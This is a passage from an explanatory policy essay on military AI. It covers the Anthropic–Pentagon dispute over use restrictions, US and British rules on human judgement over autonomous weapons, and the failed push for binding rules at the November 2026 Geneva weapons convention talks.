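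The word "lawful" doesn't settle the matter either, because the government decides in the first instance what is lawful. It decided that the boat strikes were lawful, so a promise to use a model only lawfully would have allowed the government to use the model for those strikes.

Both sides have outside support. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, and Catholic theologians argued that it conforms with church teaching (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Such statements give the state a reason to control a company's product, but they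 also give the company grounds for refusing to put it in a weapon.

Much depends on when the company uses its veto. If the government reads a condition before signing, it has time to negotiate, find another supplier or build its own model. A hidden restriction, or one that the maker adds in an update during a war, could leave soldiers without a tool they were relying on. The Pentagon was right to fear such restrictions, but Judge Lin found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Neither contract terms nor a company's constitution is a good substitute for legislation. If Congress banned certain uses, the ban would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it.

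### Does American policy still require human judgement?

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lawfare calls it a widespread misperception that the directive bans certain kinds of weapon. Many people have read it as a ban on weapons that fire without human approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement.

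The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 update makes clear what an "appropriate level" is. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when and where to launch a drone that then picks its own targets, so OpenAI's clause may forbid little.

The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Certain officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

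In January 2026 a Pentagon memo announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. It told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and created a body that could waive requirements not found in statute. The memo did not repeal the directive, though some accounts treat it as the end of the human judgement requirement. OpenAI's contract cited the directive the following month. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, which would make little sense if it were no longer in force. Tan wrote in July, so the deadline had passed by late October. It is unclear whether a revised text keeps the requirement.

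The January memo therefore left the requirement in place on paper, but the department can rewrite or waive it without asking Congress because it is the department's own policy. A use that breached only the directive would arguably still be a "lawful use" under the new contracts.

Officials may not follow such policies carefully. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an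 early stage, and ten is a small sample. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of such systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command should exist in about a year.

### The British position

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is about as flexible as the American one. The ministry did not promise that a person would approve each attack, and did not discuss what should happen if a machine declined one.

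A House of Lords committee examined the policy in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. Without one, Parliament could hardly tell whether ministers were keeping their word. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition, partly because it feared a definition would soon be out of date, but repeated that people would keep control of British nuclear weapons.

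British governments have generally argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Britain did not join the Irish-led group of 50 states that called in October 2026 for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

### Geneva, November 2026

The Irish-led group wanted the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to start treaty negotiations. It planned for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations.

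The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). After an all-night session, the delegates gave up on a negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). They settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The expert group may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but another meeting would have to agree.

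Russia was one of several obstacles. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, drawing on The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the report that France and Germany had joined the call for a strict mandate a month earlier. Diplomats said the American delegation had looked for a compromise, although Washington did not want a binding treaty either. At an earlier session, the American and Russian delegations had removed the draft's requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

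That requirement would have helped against machine errors, provided the person had enough time and information. It would have done little against a criminal commander, who could check the target himself and approve it. The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further and bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. This would avoid the override problem for the weapons it covered, because a person would have to decide to fire at other people and could refuse.

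Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and urged states to start work at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down. States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. No single government could block such a treaty, but Russia and the United States did not join the earlier two.
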